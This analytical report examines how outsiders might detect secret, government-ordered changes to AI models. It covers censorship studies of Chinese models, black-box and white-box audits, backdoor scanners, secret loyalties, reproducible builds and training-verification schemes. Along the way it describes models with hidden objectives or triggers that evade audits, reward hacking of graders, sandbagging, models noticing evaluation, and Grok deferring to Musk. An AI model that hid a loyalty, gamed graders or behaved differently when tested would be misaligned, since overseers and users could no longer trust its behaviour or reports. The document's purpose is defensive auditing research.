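The published prompts got their first serious test in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders pointed to a line in the public prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line, but a few days later it mainly blamed other instructions, which a code update had reactivated for 16 hours. The published prompt helped outsiders find a possible cause, but it didn't lead them to what xAI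 considered the main one.

Within days of those posts, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and users noticed that it looked up Musk's views on controversial subjects. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison got the model to repeat its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok's reasoning treated Musk's opinions as relevant because it could identify itself as xAI's model and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt to stop the behaviour.

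*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, a description that fits Grok 4. The paper argues that the public can scrutinise a loyalty that a developer writes into its specification, but not one that the developer conceals. If Willison's guess is right, Grok 4 fell between these two cases, because its deference to Musk was neither written down nor deliberately hidden.

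Reading the prompt ruled out the simplest explanation, but it could not show whether xAI had trained the model to defer to Musk or the behaviour had developed by accident. People noticed the behaviour only because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had absorbed its owner's opinions in training would have had nothing to look up, and readers would have seen only a one-word answer.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. These prompts help people understand how the apps behave, but as with xAI's file, readers have to trust that the published versions are the ones in use. A public log of prompts, with proof of which one the servers are running, would reduce the need for trust.

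### Which promise would the secret order break?

In the running example, a government orders a developer to relax a safeguard for a small group of accounts and tell nobody. Whether this breaks a published promise depends on the developer and the product.

If the accounts are ordinary ChatGPT accounts and the safeguard is a root rule, OpenAI would break the Model Spec by relaxing the safeguard, since no system message may override a root rule. Keeping the change secret would also break OpenAI's promise to disclose significant changes. If the safeguard is a lower-level rule, the exception for legal compliance might cover the change, and only the secrecy would break a promise. If the accounts reach the model through OpenAI's service for businesses, the disclosure promise doesn't apply either.

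At Anthropic, the order would conflict with the company's aim to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with the constitution, which it calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic's promise to use system cards to report shortcomings would help less, because it covers behaviour that departs from the company's intentions, and Anthropic would intend the exception, if only under duress. The constitution might not apply in full if Anthropic gave the group a specialised model.

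Microsoft's draft would settle little, because it was not yet guiding the training of any model when Microsoft published it.

The developer's lawyers and some of its engineers would know about the breach, but the gag order would bind them. The users in the group under surveillance could also notice. They can't see the answers other people get, but they can read in the specification what those answers should be. If the model helps with something the specification says it should refuse, they have a reason to be suspicious.

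Most people would be pleased that the model had helped and wouldn't report it. Anyone who did would have trouble convincing others, who would get the normal refusal when they sent the same request. They would assume the report described another training error or was made up.

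## Can testing a model reveal a hidden change?

One user's report of a strange answer is weak evidence of a hidden change. A tester can do better by sending many prompts and comparing the answers with those the model should give, or with another model's answers. How well this works depends largely on whether the tester knows the subject of the change.

### Chinese models and published content rules

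In China, testers do know which subjects to check, because the rules are published. Since August 15, 2023, they have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine companies or shut them down. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that one developer had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

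Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

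Asking in English reduced refusals by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that training on Chinese text already shaped by censorship is not the whole explanation. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which lower capability or greater caution alone would not explain. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, refused least. These results are consistent with the rules having changed the models, though Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot establish the cause.

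Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones with a more precise method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and made three versions of each, changing only the city names and the word for the government. These are the shares of English requests that the models refused:

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
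|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Chinese models** | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| **Four American models** | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

An auditor can use matched requests like these without a copy of the model from before the change. A model that is cautious about all politics would refuse every version of a request, so a difference in responses has to come from the detail that varies between versions.

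The method can also show what a restriction targets. The Chinese models refused 24% of requests to express support for the government but 54% of requests to organise people in support of it. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

Even so, a gap does not prove that a government ordered it. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though nobody suggests that the Chinese government ordered this.

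Testers can also miss much of an effect by measuring the wrong thing. The Chinese models deflected the user in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, giving heavy qualifications or a referral to official channels instead of helping or refusing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so an auditor who worked only in English would have thought the model fairly free of censorship.

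The published rules don't give testers a complete list of subjects either. CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, describes three European assessments that found content controls extending well beyond China's domestic politics. In one, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonia's security.

### Which part of the system changed?

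These tests measure what the whole system does, so it can be hard to tell which part is responsible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is also in the weights. Researchers can separate the two because DeepSeek published the weights, which lets anyone run the model without the app. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter.

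Published weights also let researchers compare the internal activity of two models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers took a version that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions and adjusted it until its internal activity matched the finished version's on harmless prompts. The two versions still differed most on politically sensitive Chinese topics, out of all the topic groups the researchers tried. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 showed no such difference.

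*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a similar pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, linked to Chinese government positions. The method looks for differences between models without requiring the user to specify them in advance. That would be very useful to an auditor who doesn't know what a government has ordered, but the auditor needs the weights of both the suspect model and a model that the order did not affect.

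The location of a change also determines how far it spreads, because a filter affects only the service that runs it, while a change in the weights is present in every copy. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a more hopeful result from CTGT, an American AI company. CTGT trained a separate model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 matched pairs of prompts, and found that the new model had not inherited the censorship. The findings are compatible because learning from a model's answers is different from building on its weights. CTGT also tried only one pair of models.

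### Rare behaviour and the limits of sampling

American officials also worry that Chinese models contain backdoors that could leak users' information. Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one, but ordinary testing would probably miss a behaviour that rarely appears.

Suppose a changed model misbehaves on one prompt in ten million. A tester who sends 100,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. A 95% chance would take about 30 million prompts. Yet on a service that answers a billion prompts a day, the model would misbehave about 100 times a day.

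By the same arithmetic, if N random tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident only that the behaviour's true rate is below about 3/N. After 100,000 clean tests, that limit is about one prompt in 33,000, which is 300 times the rate in the example. The limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the tester would recognise the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, random prompts will almost never contain that phrase.

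Testers need far fewer prompts to find a hidden change if they know which subject it affects. Suppose all the bad answers concern one subject, which makes up a millionth of ordinary prompts, and the model misbehaves on a tenth of prompts about it. The overall rate is then one in ten million, so a tester using ordinary prompts would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. A tester who knows the subject would need only 29 prompts about it. This is why studies of Chinese models could find large effects with a few hundred questions.

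If a safeguard is relaxed for only a few accounts, a tester whose own account gets the normal version won't see the change, even if they know which subject it affects. Someone in the affected group could detect it by sending the same requests from an account outside the group and comparing the responses, but they would first need a reason to try.

Random testing can also fail because a model may behave differently during a test. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that models can detect when someone is evaluating them. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

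### Audits with and without the weights

A black-box audit is limited to sending prompts and reading replies. A white-box audit also examines the model's weights and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary black-box tests can detect a consistent political bias fairly easily but are unlikely to uncover a hidden trigger. For national security uses, they recommend combining white-box methods with audits of the training data.

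In a well-known 2025 test of auditors, researchers made a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective was to exploit quirks in the automated graders that developers use in training, which score some answers higher for no good reason. This led the model to do odd things, such as recommend films in answers about other subjects.

Auditors' success depended heavily on their access to the model and its training data. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, auditors identified the objective after finding the training data that produced it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) add in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that methods for reading the model's internal activity could also recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

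In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public copy of the model for others to practise on. An automated questioner held 100 conversations with it and almost never got it to reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew what the objective was. Two indirect ways of questioning it, which had worked occasionally on the original, also failed.

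Inside the model, however, the researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or showed several other quirks. An auditor might have noticed this and asked what the quirks had in common. But the pattern also appeared with ordinary text about chemistry and technology, and Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether it would have led a team to the answer.

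Access to the weights can help less than one might expect. *AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 models with hidden behaviours and an automated investigator that can use different sets of tools. The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own were much less useful to the investigator, perhaps because it could not interpret their results well. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

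The trading firm Jane Street ran a public challenge to find the triggers hidden in several models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that one entrant found some of them with white-box methods after prompting and a look at internal activity had failed. The entrants knew that every model had a trigger, whereas an auditor looking for a change made under a secret government order would not know whether there was anything to find.

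An audit's result also depends on whether someone is trying to mislead the auditors. In an exercise described in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, auditors facing a team that wanted to mislead them did no better than tossing a coin, correctly classifying only one of five models, and two of five with more access.

Most outsiders can do only black-box audits of the leading closed models, because the developers keep the weights private. A large customer may get better terms, as the Department of War did when it tested each new version of Claude before installing it. Even an auditor with access to weights has to trust that the developer is serving those same weights. A developer under a gag order could hand over the normal version, and the audit would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

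### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in models with published weights. These backdoors are behaviours that a model learned in training and shows only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. People can run the scanner without knowing the phrase or the behaviour it triggers.

It relies on three signs that Microsoft's researchers found in models with backdoors:

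- The model pays unusual attention to the trigger, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied.
- It tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, and testers can get it to repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- It often responds to an incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger.

The scanner first extracts text that the model has memorised. It then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against these signs and ranks them as possible triggers. This avoids the sampling problem, because the candidates come from the memorised text and nobody has to come across the trigger by chance.

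Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and found that it worked with few false alarms. Leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft says it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

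Scanning the weights for a trigger would not help much with the relaxed safeguard, even if outsiders had the weights. If the developer switches off a filter for chosen accounts, the weights contain no trigger to find.

### Has the service swapped its model?

Another group of tests checks whether a service is running the model it advertises. Researchers developed them mainly to catch companies that sell access to a well-known open-weight model but run a cheaper version.

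*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a way to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. The auditor needs a trusted copy of that model. The auditor scores answers from the service and the copy, then records where the service's answers rank among the copy's. Every rank is equally likely if both are the same model, so if the service's answers cluster at certain ranks, it is probably running a different one. A provider could try to cheat by recognising the auditor's prompts and answering those with the advertised model, so the test avoids specially constructed prompts.

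An honest service may run the same model on different chips or with slightly different settings, so a useful test must tolerate small differences. *API-TAIL* raised no more false alarms than intended on 26 honest services. It could also detect a swap that affected one request in ten, using a few hundred requests that cost cents.

*Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method of this kind, can show that a service behaves differently from the model it advertises. But text alone can't prove which component changed or whether anybody changed it on purpose, because a new filter, a software bug and a secret order could all produce the same result.

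Outsiders have no trusted copy of closed models such as Claude or GPT. They can save a model's answers today and compare them with its answers next month, which may show that something has changed. But developers update their systems so often that most changes found this way would be innocent. Saved answers would be more useful if developers announced every update.

### Secret loyalties

A government might want more than a missing safeguard, such as a model with a secret loyalty, deliberately trained to work in the government's favour without users, operators or auditors knowing. Researchers use the term "principal" for the actor such a model serves, which could be a state, a company or a single executive. A model that steered users towards a government's position while claiming to be neutral would have a secret loyalty if someone had made it do so on purpose. The relaxed safeguard would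 not count as one, because the model would only be refusing less.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes secret loyalties by how often they operate and how much freedom the model has. A narrow loyalty might appear only after a password and produce one fixed action, while a broad one would have the model look for opportunities in every conversation and choose how to help the principal it secretly serves. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that standard scanners try to reconstruct a fixed trigger, which some secret loyalties may not have.

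Lamerton and Roger found that narrow secret loyalties were hard to detect from outside, but monitoring the training data could expose them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of machine-learning model can contain backdoors that no practical test would find.

Only a limited number of people and institutions are plausible principals, which helps an auditor. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 are high-priority, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Including technical staff with access to training would add another 500 to 2,000. An auditor can write matched prompts that differ only in which of these people benefits, much as Liu and colleagues changed only the country. If the concern is a government order, the list is shorter, since few governments have legal power over any one developer.

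### Who controls the evidence?

Some researchers think that defenders have the overall advantage. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that anyone who tampers with a model has to go through systems that the developer controls, and so leaves traces in logs, training data, code histories and the weights. The auditors' success with training data in the 2025 exercise supports this. People who tamper also risk their careers and freedom, so a good chance of getting caught may deter them.

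*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that one actor is unlikely to get into every leading company at once. Customers could therefore give the same task to models from several companies and investigate when one gives a suspiciously different answer.

These arguments are good when the threat is a spy or a rogue employee, but much weaker when the developer makes the change on a government's orders. The logs may then record everything accurately, but the developer holds them and the gag order forbids it to show them to anyone. Fear of punishment deters employees from disclosing the change rather than from making it, because an employee who discloses it risks prison.

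Comparing models from different companies also works less well, since a government can give the same order to every developer in its jurisdiction. Customers could still compare those models with foreign ones. Pan and Xu's study depended on the American models not having to follow the Chinese rules. A comparison with a model from a country that had imposed a similar order would show much less.

Two papers on secret loyalties describe part of this problem. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that senior leaders can bypass monitoring, and that the leading companies probably lack the logging and security they would need. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that someone with access to the training pipeline could also compromise the system that monitors the model. It advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test.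 If a government is the suspect, the testers would also need to be independent of that government.

The traces still have some value. Several employees would probably have to know about a change, and one of them might leak the evidence. A court might also order the company to produce its records years later. Outsiders would have a better chance of using those records if someone beyond the government's reach held copies, or at least hashes, before the government ordered the change.

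## Can outsiders rebuild a model, or check how it was trained?

If tests of a finished model find nothing, outsiders might still learn something from how the developer made it. They can often check how ordinary software was made by building the program themselves and comparing it with the one the developer distributes. Nobody can yet do this for a leading AI model, and most of the substitute methods are small prototypes.

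### Rebuilding ordinary software

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into an executable, which computers run and people can hardly read. Someone who tampers with this step can therefore change the executable and leave the source clean. In December 2020, news broke that attackers had done this to Orion, a product of the software company SolarWinds, and had used it to get into several branches of the US government.

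Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a subtler version decades earlier in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He explained how he altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made the compiler recognise its own source too and insert both alterations into each new copy of itself. He could then restore the clean source, and the compiler would keep passing on the alterations with "no trace in source anywhere".

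A reproducible build deals with the simpler case, in which the compiler is honest but someone has tampered with the product. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe how it works:

1. The developer publishes the source code and the exact version of every tool that the build needs.
2. Several independent people build the program on their own machines.
3. Each of them publishes a hash of the result.
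4. A user hashes the downloaded copy and refuses to run it if the hash differs from theirs.

Getting identical results from honest builders is the hard part. Many tools write the current date into the executable, the most common cause of a mismatch. Others include the name of the build folder, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages, looks for these problems by building each package twice under conditions that differ in more than 30 ways, including a clock set 18 months ahead for the second build.

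By 2021, more than 95% of the packages in Debian's development branch were reproducible. Gevers (2026) announced in May, in *bits from the release team*, that new packages that fail the reproducibility test can no longer enter the branch that will become the next release. Packages already there cannot move to a new version that breaks reproducibility. In a follow-up, Gevers (2026) said that there would be exceptions and hoped that their number would fall. Among packages that are the same for every type of processor, 98.29% are now reproducible, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site citing It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*.

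### Wheeler's check on the compiler

Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem, because everyone who uses the same compromised compiler gets the same compromised program. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test for this, which requires a second compiler that the tester trusts not to contain the same trick.

Suppose the suspect compiler is meant to be the result of compiling its own source. The tester first compiles that source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source specifies, although its machine code looks different from the suspect's. The tester then compiles the same source again with the new compiler. The final result matches the suspect compiler bit for bit unless the suspect contains a hidden alteration, which the final result lacks.

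Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a small compiler that was deliberately corrupted. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to make matching changes to both the suspect compiler and the one the tester happened to choose.

### How rebuilding protects developers from pressure

The Tor Project makes a browser that helps people use the internet anonymously, so it expects governments to attack it. One of its developers spent more than two months making the browser reproducible. The project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* argues that nobody can keep a signing key, or even an offline build machine, safe from an attacker with a state's resources. If anyone can rebuild the browser, an attacker gains much less by taking over one machine. *Deterministic Builds Part Two* adds that any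 number of builders can sign the list of hashes, so stealing one key is not enough either.

In 2016, during Apple's dispute with the FBI, the Tor Project applied the same reasoning to legal pressure, saying that reproducible builds remove "single points of compromise or coercion" from its build process. Its browser also fetches updates anonymously, which makes it hard to send a doctored version to one person. The project said it had never received a legal demand for a backdoor. But in a comment below the statement, a staff member wrote that people had occasionally threatened employees and volunteers with violence, so the project wanted enough redundancy that it "cannot honor such extra-legal demands".

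Krey (2016), a subscriber to a Tor mailing list, thought that a single person rebuilding the program, or one automated checker, was enough to rule out secret changes to the compiled version (*FBI harassing Tor devs*). In Krey's view, a government would instead need a backdoor that looked like a reasonable change to the source, and would have to force a developer to add it publicly and defend it when colleagues reviewed it.

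For AI developers who fear a secret order, this would be the main attraction of reproducible builds.

### Flaws in the published source

Rebuilding a program shows that it matches its source, but the source may contain a flaw. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years earning the project's trust and becoming a maintainer.

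*Build Code is Still Code* describes how the attackers disguised the malicious code as test files in the public source. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains that the instructions for activating it were in a separate release archive that Jia Tan had signed. Many Linux distributions built xz from that archive. Since xz builds reproducibly, anyone who rebuilt it from the same archive would have got the same backdoor and a matching hash. Freund found the backdoor only because he was investigating why remote logins had become half a second slower.

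Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the archive and once from the public source, and investigating any difference between the results. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests preventing the compiling stage of a build from reading test files. Either defence would have caught the xz backdoor, but not one that sat entirely in the ordinary source code, like the constant that an intruder changed at Juniper.

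### Why a retrained model doesn't match

The nearest equivalent of source code for an AI model is the training data, the training program and its settings. The weights correspond to the executable. An outsider with all the inputs could train the model again, but would almost certainly get different weights.

One reason is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the answer. In the format that most programming languages use by default:

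- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Each step of training adds up very long lists of numbers. Many chips share the work, and small differences in timing can change the order in which the system combines their results, which can change the last digit of the total. This produces slightly different weights, and the next step starts from those weights. Over many thousands of steps, the differences can grow until two runs of the same training produce models that sometimes give different answers.

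Cesarano and Monperrus therefore conclude that hashing a model's weights shows nothing about whether the developer followed the procedure it describes.

Developers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random choices and the order of the data and additions. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for training models, has a setting that makes it use only repeatable operations. These are often slower, and results may still differ between types of hardware or versions of PyTorch. An outsider would therefore need the same kind of chips and the same software as the developer, perhaps years later.

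Outsiders would also have to pay for the training. Tor's volunteers can rebuild its browser on an ordinary computer, but retraining a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations could afford this even once, let alone for every update.

### Models with public data and code

Some developers publish nearly everything an outsider would need to rebuild a model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models with 154 saved versions of each and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and weights of its OLMo models. These models are much less capable than the leading closed ones, whose developers treat their data and methods as trade secrets.

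Public training data helps outsiders check a model even if nobody repeats the whole training run. People can search the data for examples that teach a model to ignore a safeguard, much as they would inspect a program's source code. They can also repeat only the final stages, where developers do much of their safety training. The new weights would not match the official ones exactly, but if the official model complied with dangerous requests far more often than several retrained copies did, outsiders would have reason to ask the developer why.

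Checking a model by retraining it would be slower and less certain than comparing two hashes. Even without tampering, retraining can change how often a model refuses requests, so researchers would need several runs to learn how much variation is normal.

### Checking the training without repeating it

Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to produce evidence while it trains a model, so that outsiders have less to check afterwards. These methods differ mainly in how much outsiders have to trust the developer.

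| Method | What the developer records | Who can check it | Which cheater it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provenance record** | Hashes of the data, code, settings and weights | Anyone with the files, at almost no cost | Someone who swaps a file afterwards |
| **Partial replay** | Copies of the weights from many points in the run | Someone with the data, the code and suitable chips | A developer that misreports many steps |
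| **Statistical test of the data** | Saved weights and the claimed data | Someone with both, fairly cheaply | A developer that lists data it didn't use |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | A mathematical proof of each step | Anyone, but producing the proof is very expensive | A developer that misreports any step |
| **Fingerprints with random replay** | A fingerprint of every step and the results of spot checks | Someone with the final weights, cheaply | A developer that misreports enough steps |

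A provenance record is the easiest to produce. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that it should list the dataset versions, how the developer sampled from them, the training scripts, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The developer signs the record together with a hash of the finished weights. Before a company uses the model, an automated gate checks the record and admits the model, blocks it or holds it for human review. Tan and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results.

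The signature stops someone else from attaching the record to different weights, but the developer can still sign a false record. The *AIBoMGen* prototype tries to solve this by running the training and signing the record itself, instead of leaving both to the developer. In its tests, the platform reliably detected altered files and added almost no overhead to training.

*AIBoMGen* does not let developers run their own code, because that code could interfere with the record. Developers must choose from approved procedures, which so far cover only simple tasks such as sorting images into categories. A leading AI company could not work this way because it constantly changes its training methods. The paper also suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, but this would not protect against an order from the same government.

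### Replaying parts of a run

In a partial replay, the developer divides the training run into segments, saves the weights at the end of each one, and publishes a hash of every saved copy. A checker then chooses some segments at random and repeats them, starting each from the saved weights. The developer can't tailor its records to the checker's choice because it has already published the hashes.

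Rounding errors matter less here than in a full rebuild, because every replayed segment starts from the developer's own saved weights and the errors have little time to grow. The checker still has to tolerate small differences, so a dishonest developer could hide small changes within that tolerance.

Suppose that there are 1,000 segments and the checker replays 50. If the developer altered only one, the checker has a 5% chance of choosing it. The chance of catching at least one altered segment rises quickly with their number:

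| Altered segments | Chance that the checker replays at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | about 40% |
| 50 | about 93% |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a developer that misreports much of its training, for example to hide how large a model it has built. They are less suited to detecting a compelled change, because relaxing one safeguard may take far less training than building the model and might fit into very few segments. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the checker would have to replay 950 of the 1,000. A better plan would be to replay all of the safety training, if it is a small enough part of the run, and sample the rest.

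Storage is another problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand saved copies would fill about 2,000 terabytes. The checker also needs the training program's working data, which takes up more space. Liu and Sharma (2026) say in *Training Witnesses* that this makes proof-of-learning, an early scheme of this type from 2021, impractical for large models.

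The checker also needs access to the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied replay as a way for rival countries to check each other's AI projects. They found that it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which they call "a tall order". A company and its outside critics would have a similar, though perhaps milder, problem.

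### Proofs of training data

Other methods are meant to prove which data a model was trained on. Some use the fact that a language model predicts a piece of text unusually well for a short time after training on it. A checker with the saved weights and the claimed data can test whether this effect appears at the right points in training.

The test takes little compute, and it can expose a developer that claims to have trained on data it never used. But if the developer has secretly added more data, the effect still appears for the declared data. Liu and Sharma point out that such methods therefore often miss additions. This is a serious weakness here, because adding training examples is an obvious way to carry out an order to change a model.

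A zero-knowledge proof is much stronger. It lets the developer prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data it used. The checker does not have to repeat the calculation or trust the developer's machines.

The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If that time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day, and training involves many thousands of updates. Some researchers argue that such proofs are possible for leading models, but Liu and Sharma describe that proposal as a sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

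### *Training Witnesses*

Liu and Sharma published their own method in September 2026. They were mainly worried about scientific papers that misreport how a model was trained, for example by leaving out that it saw the test questions. But they faced the same basic problem of how outsiders can check a training run without trusting whoever carried it out.

Their software runs alongside the training and does the following at each update:

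1. It records fingerprints of the weights, of the training program's working data and of the new batch of text, before and after the update.
2. It then uses those records to make a random choice, which selects about one update in a hundred for a replay.
3. If it has selected the update, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.
4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or replace a step unnoticed.

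The developer's machines do all this work. An outsider only has to check the finished chain of records and confirm that the final weights match it, which takes far less computing than training.

Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the software multiplies them by a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter this hash. A change that leaves the hash intact has to affect many weights, which makes the replays more likely to catch it.

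The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters and trained on two chips. With 1% of the updates replayed, training used at most 11% more memory and took at most 19% longer. At that rate, a 30-day run would take less than 36 days. The tests used the type of setup that suits the method best, in which chips spend much of their time exchanging data.

The software also caught nearly every attempt to replace, add or remove training text when the amount was large enough to meaningfully affect a model. In these tests, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which gives random replays the most chances to find one. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its fingerprint, and the check detected every altered version they reported.

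These results are impressive, given that the problem seemed far too expensive to solve a few years ago. Liu and Sharma say their system is the first of its kind to work at a practical cost on models with more than a billion parameters. However, the leading models are hundreds of times larger and train on thousands of chips, where delays and faults are much harder to manage.

The method also assumes that the developer cannot forge the signed records or alter the signing program unnoticed, even though the program runs on the developer's own machines. The program's makers have scrambled its code to make it hard to take apart. The assumption may be fair for a researcher who wants a higher place on a leaderboard, but it is weaker for a large AI company that is under orders and has a government's help. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the assumption, but it would bring back much of the computation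 that the method avoids.

Finally, the outsider needs the model's weights to confirm that they match the records. Liu and Sharma describe checks for models with public weights, and stronger checks for models whose training data is also public. They describe no checks for people who can only send prompts to a hosted model, such as most users of Claude and ChatGPT.

### Accurate records of bad training

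All these methods check whether the training matches what the developer declared. Suppose a government orders a developer to add examples that teach the model to accept requests it should refuse. The developer adds them to the dataset, trains the model as usual and records everything correctly. The hashes and every replayed segment will match, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run would be valid.

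Whether outsiders notice then depends on what they can see of the data. A hash of a secret dataset does not reveal what is in it. The records from *Training Witnesses* let people check whether a particular passage was in the training data, but only if they know or guess the passage. The project's website can also compare the records with public collections of text and show how much of the training data matches. Much of a commercial model's training data would not match anyway, because developers buy or write so much of it.

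Reading the data would not always be enough either. It is hard to predict what a model will learn from one example among billions.

An attack like Thompson's compiler may also be possible in AI training. Developers often use an existing model to write training examples for a new one, or to grade its answers. If someone has altered the older model, it might pass on some of the alteration, and nothing in the new model's training code would show this. A developer could repeat the work with an unrelated model and compare the results, much as Wheeler did with compilers. But Wheeler could expect an exact match, while two unaltered models will grade many answers differently.

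### Did the training follow the specification?

Outsiders cannot yet verify how a leading model was trained, partly because a behavioural specification is written in ordinary language, while training needs examples and scores. People at the company, often with help from other models, decide which examples fit a rule such as "use good judgement", and no formula exists that an outsider could use to check their decisions.

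A developer could allow a more limited check by including a hash of its published specification in the provenance record and showing that its graders received that version. This would expose a developer that published one document and trained its model on another. It would not show that the graders applied the specification properly, or that the model learned what they were trying to teach.

Outsiders still need to test the model, but training records could make the tests more useful by tying them to particular weights. Liu and Sharma's system can record a test's questions and answers in the same way as a training step, although their website does not check the scoring. A developer could then show exactly which model produced its published safety results.

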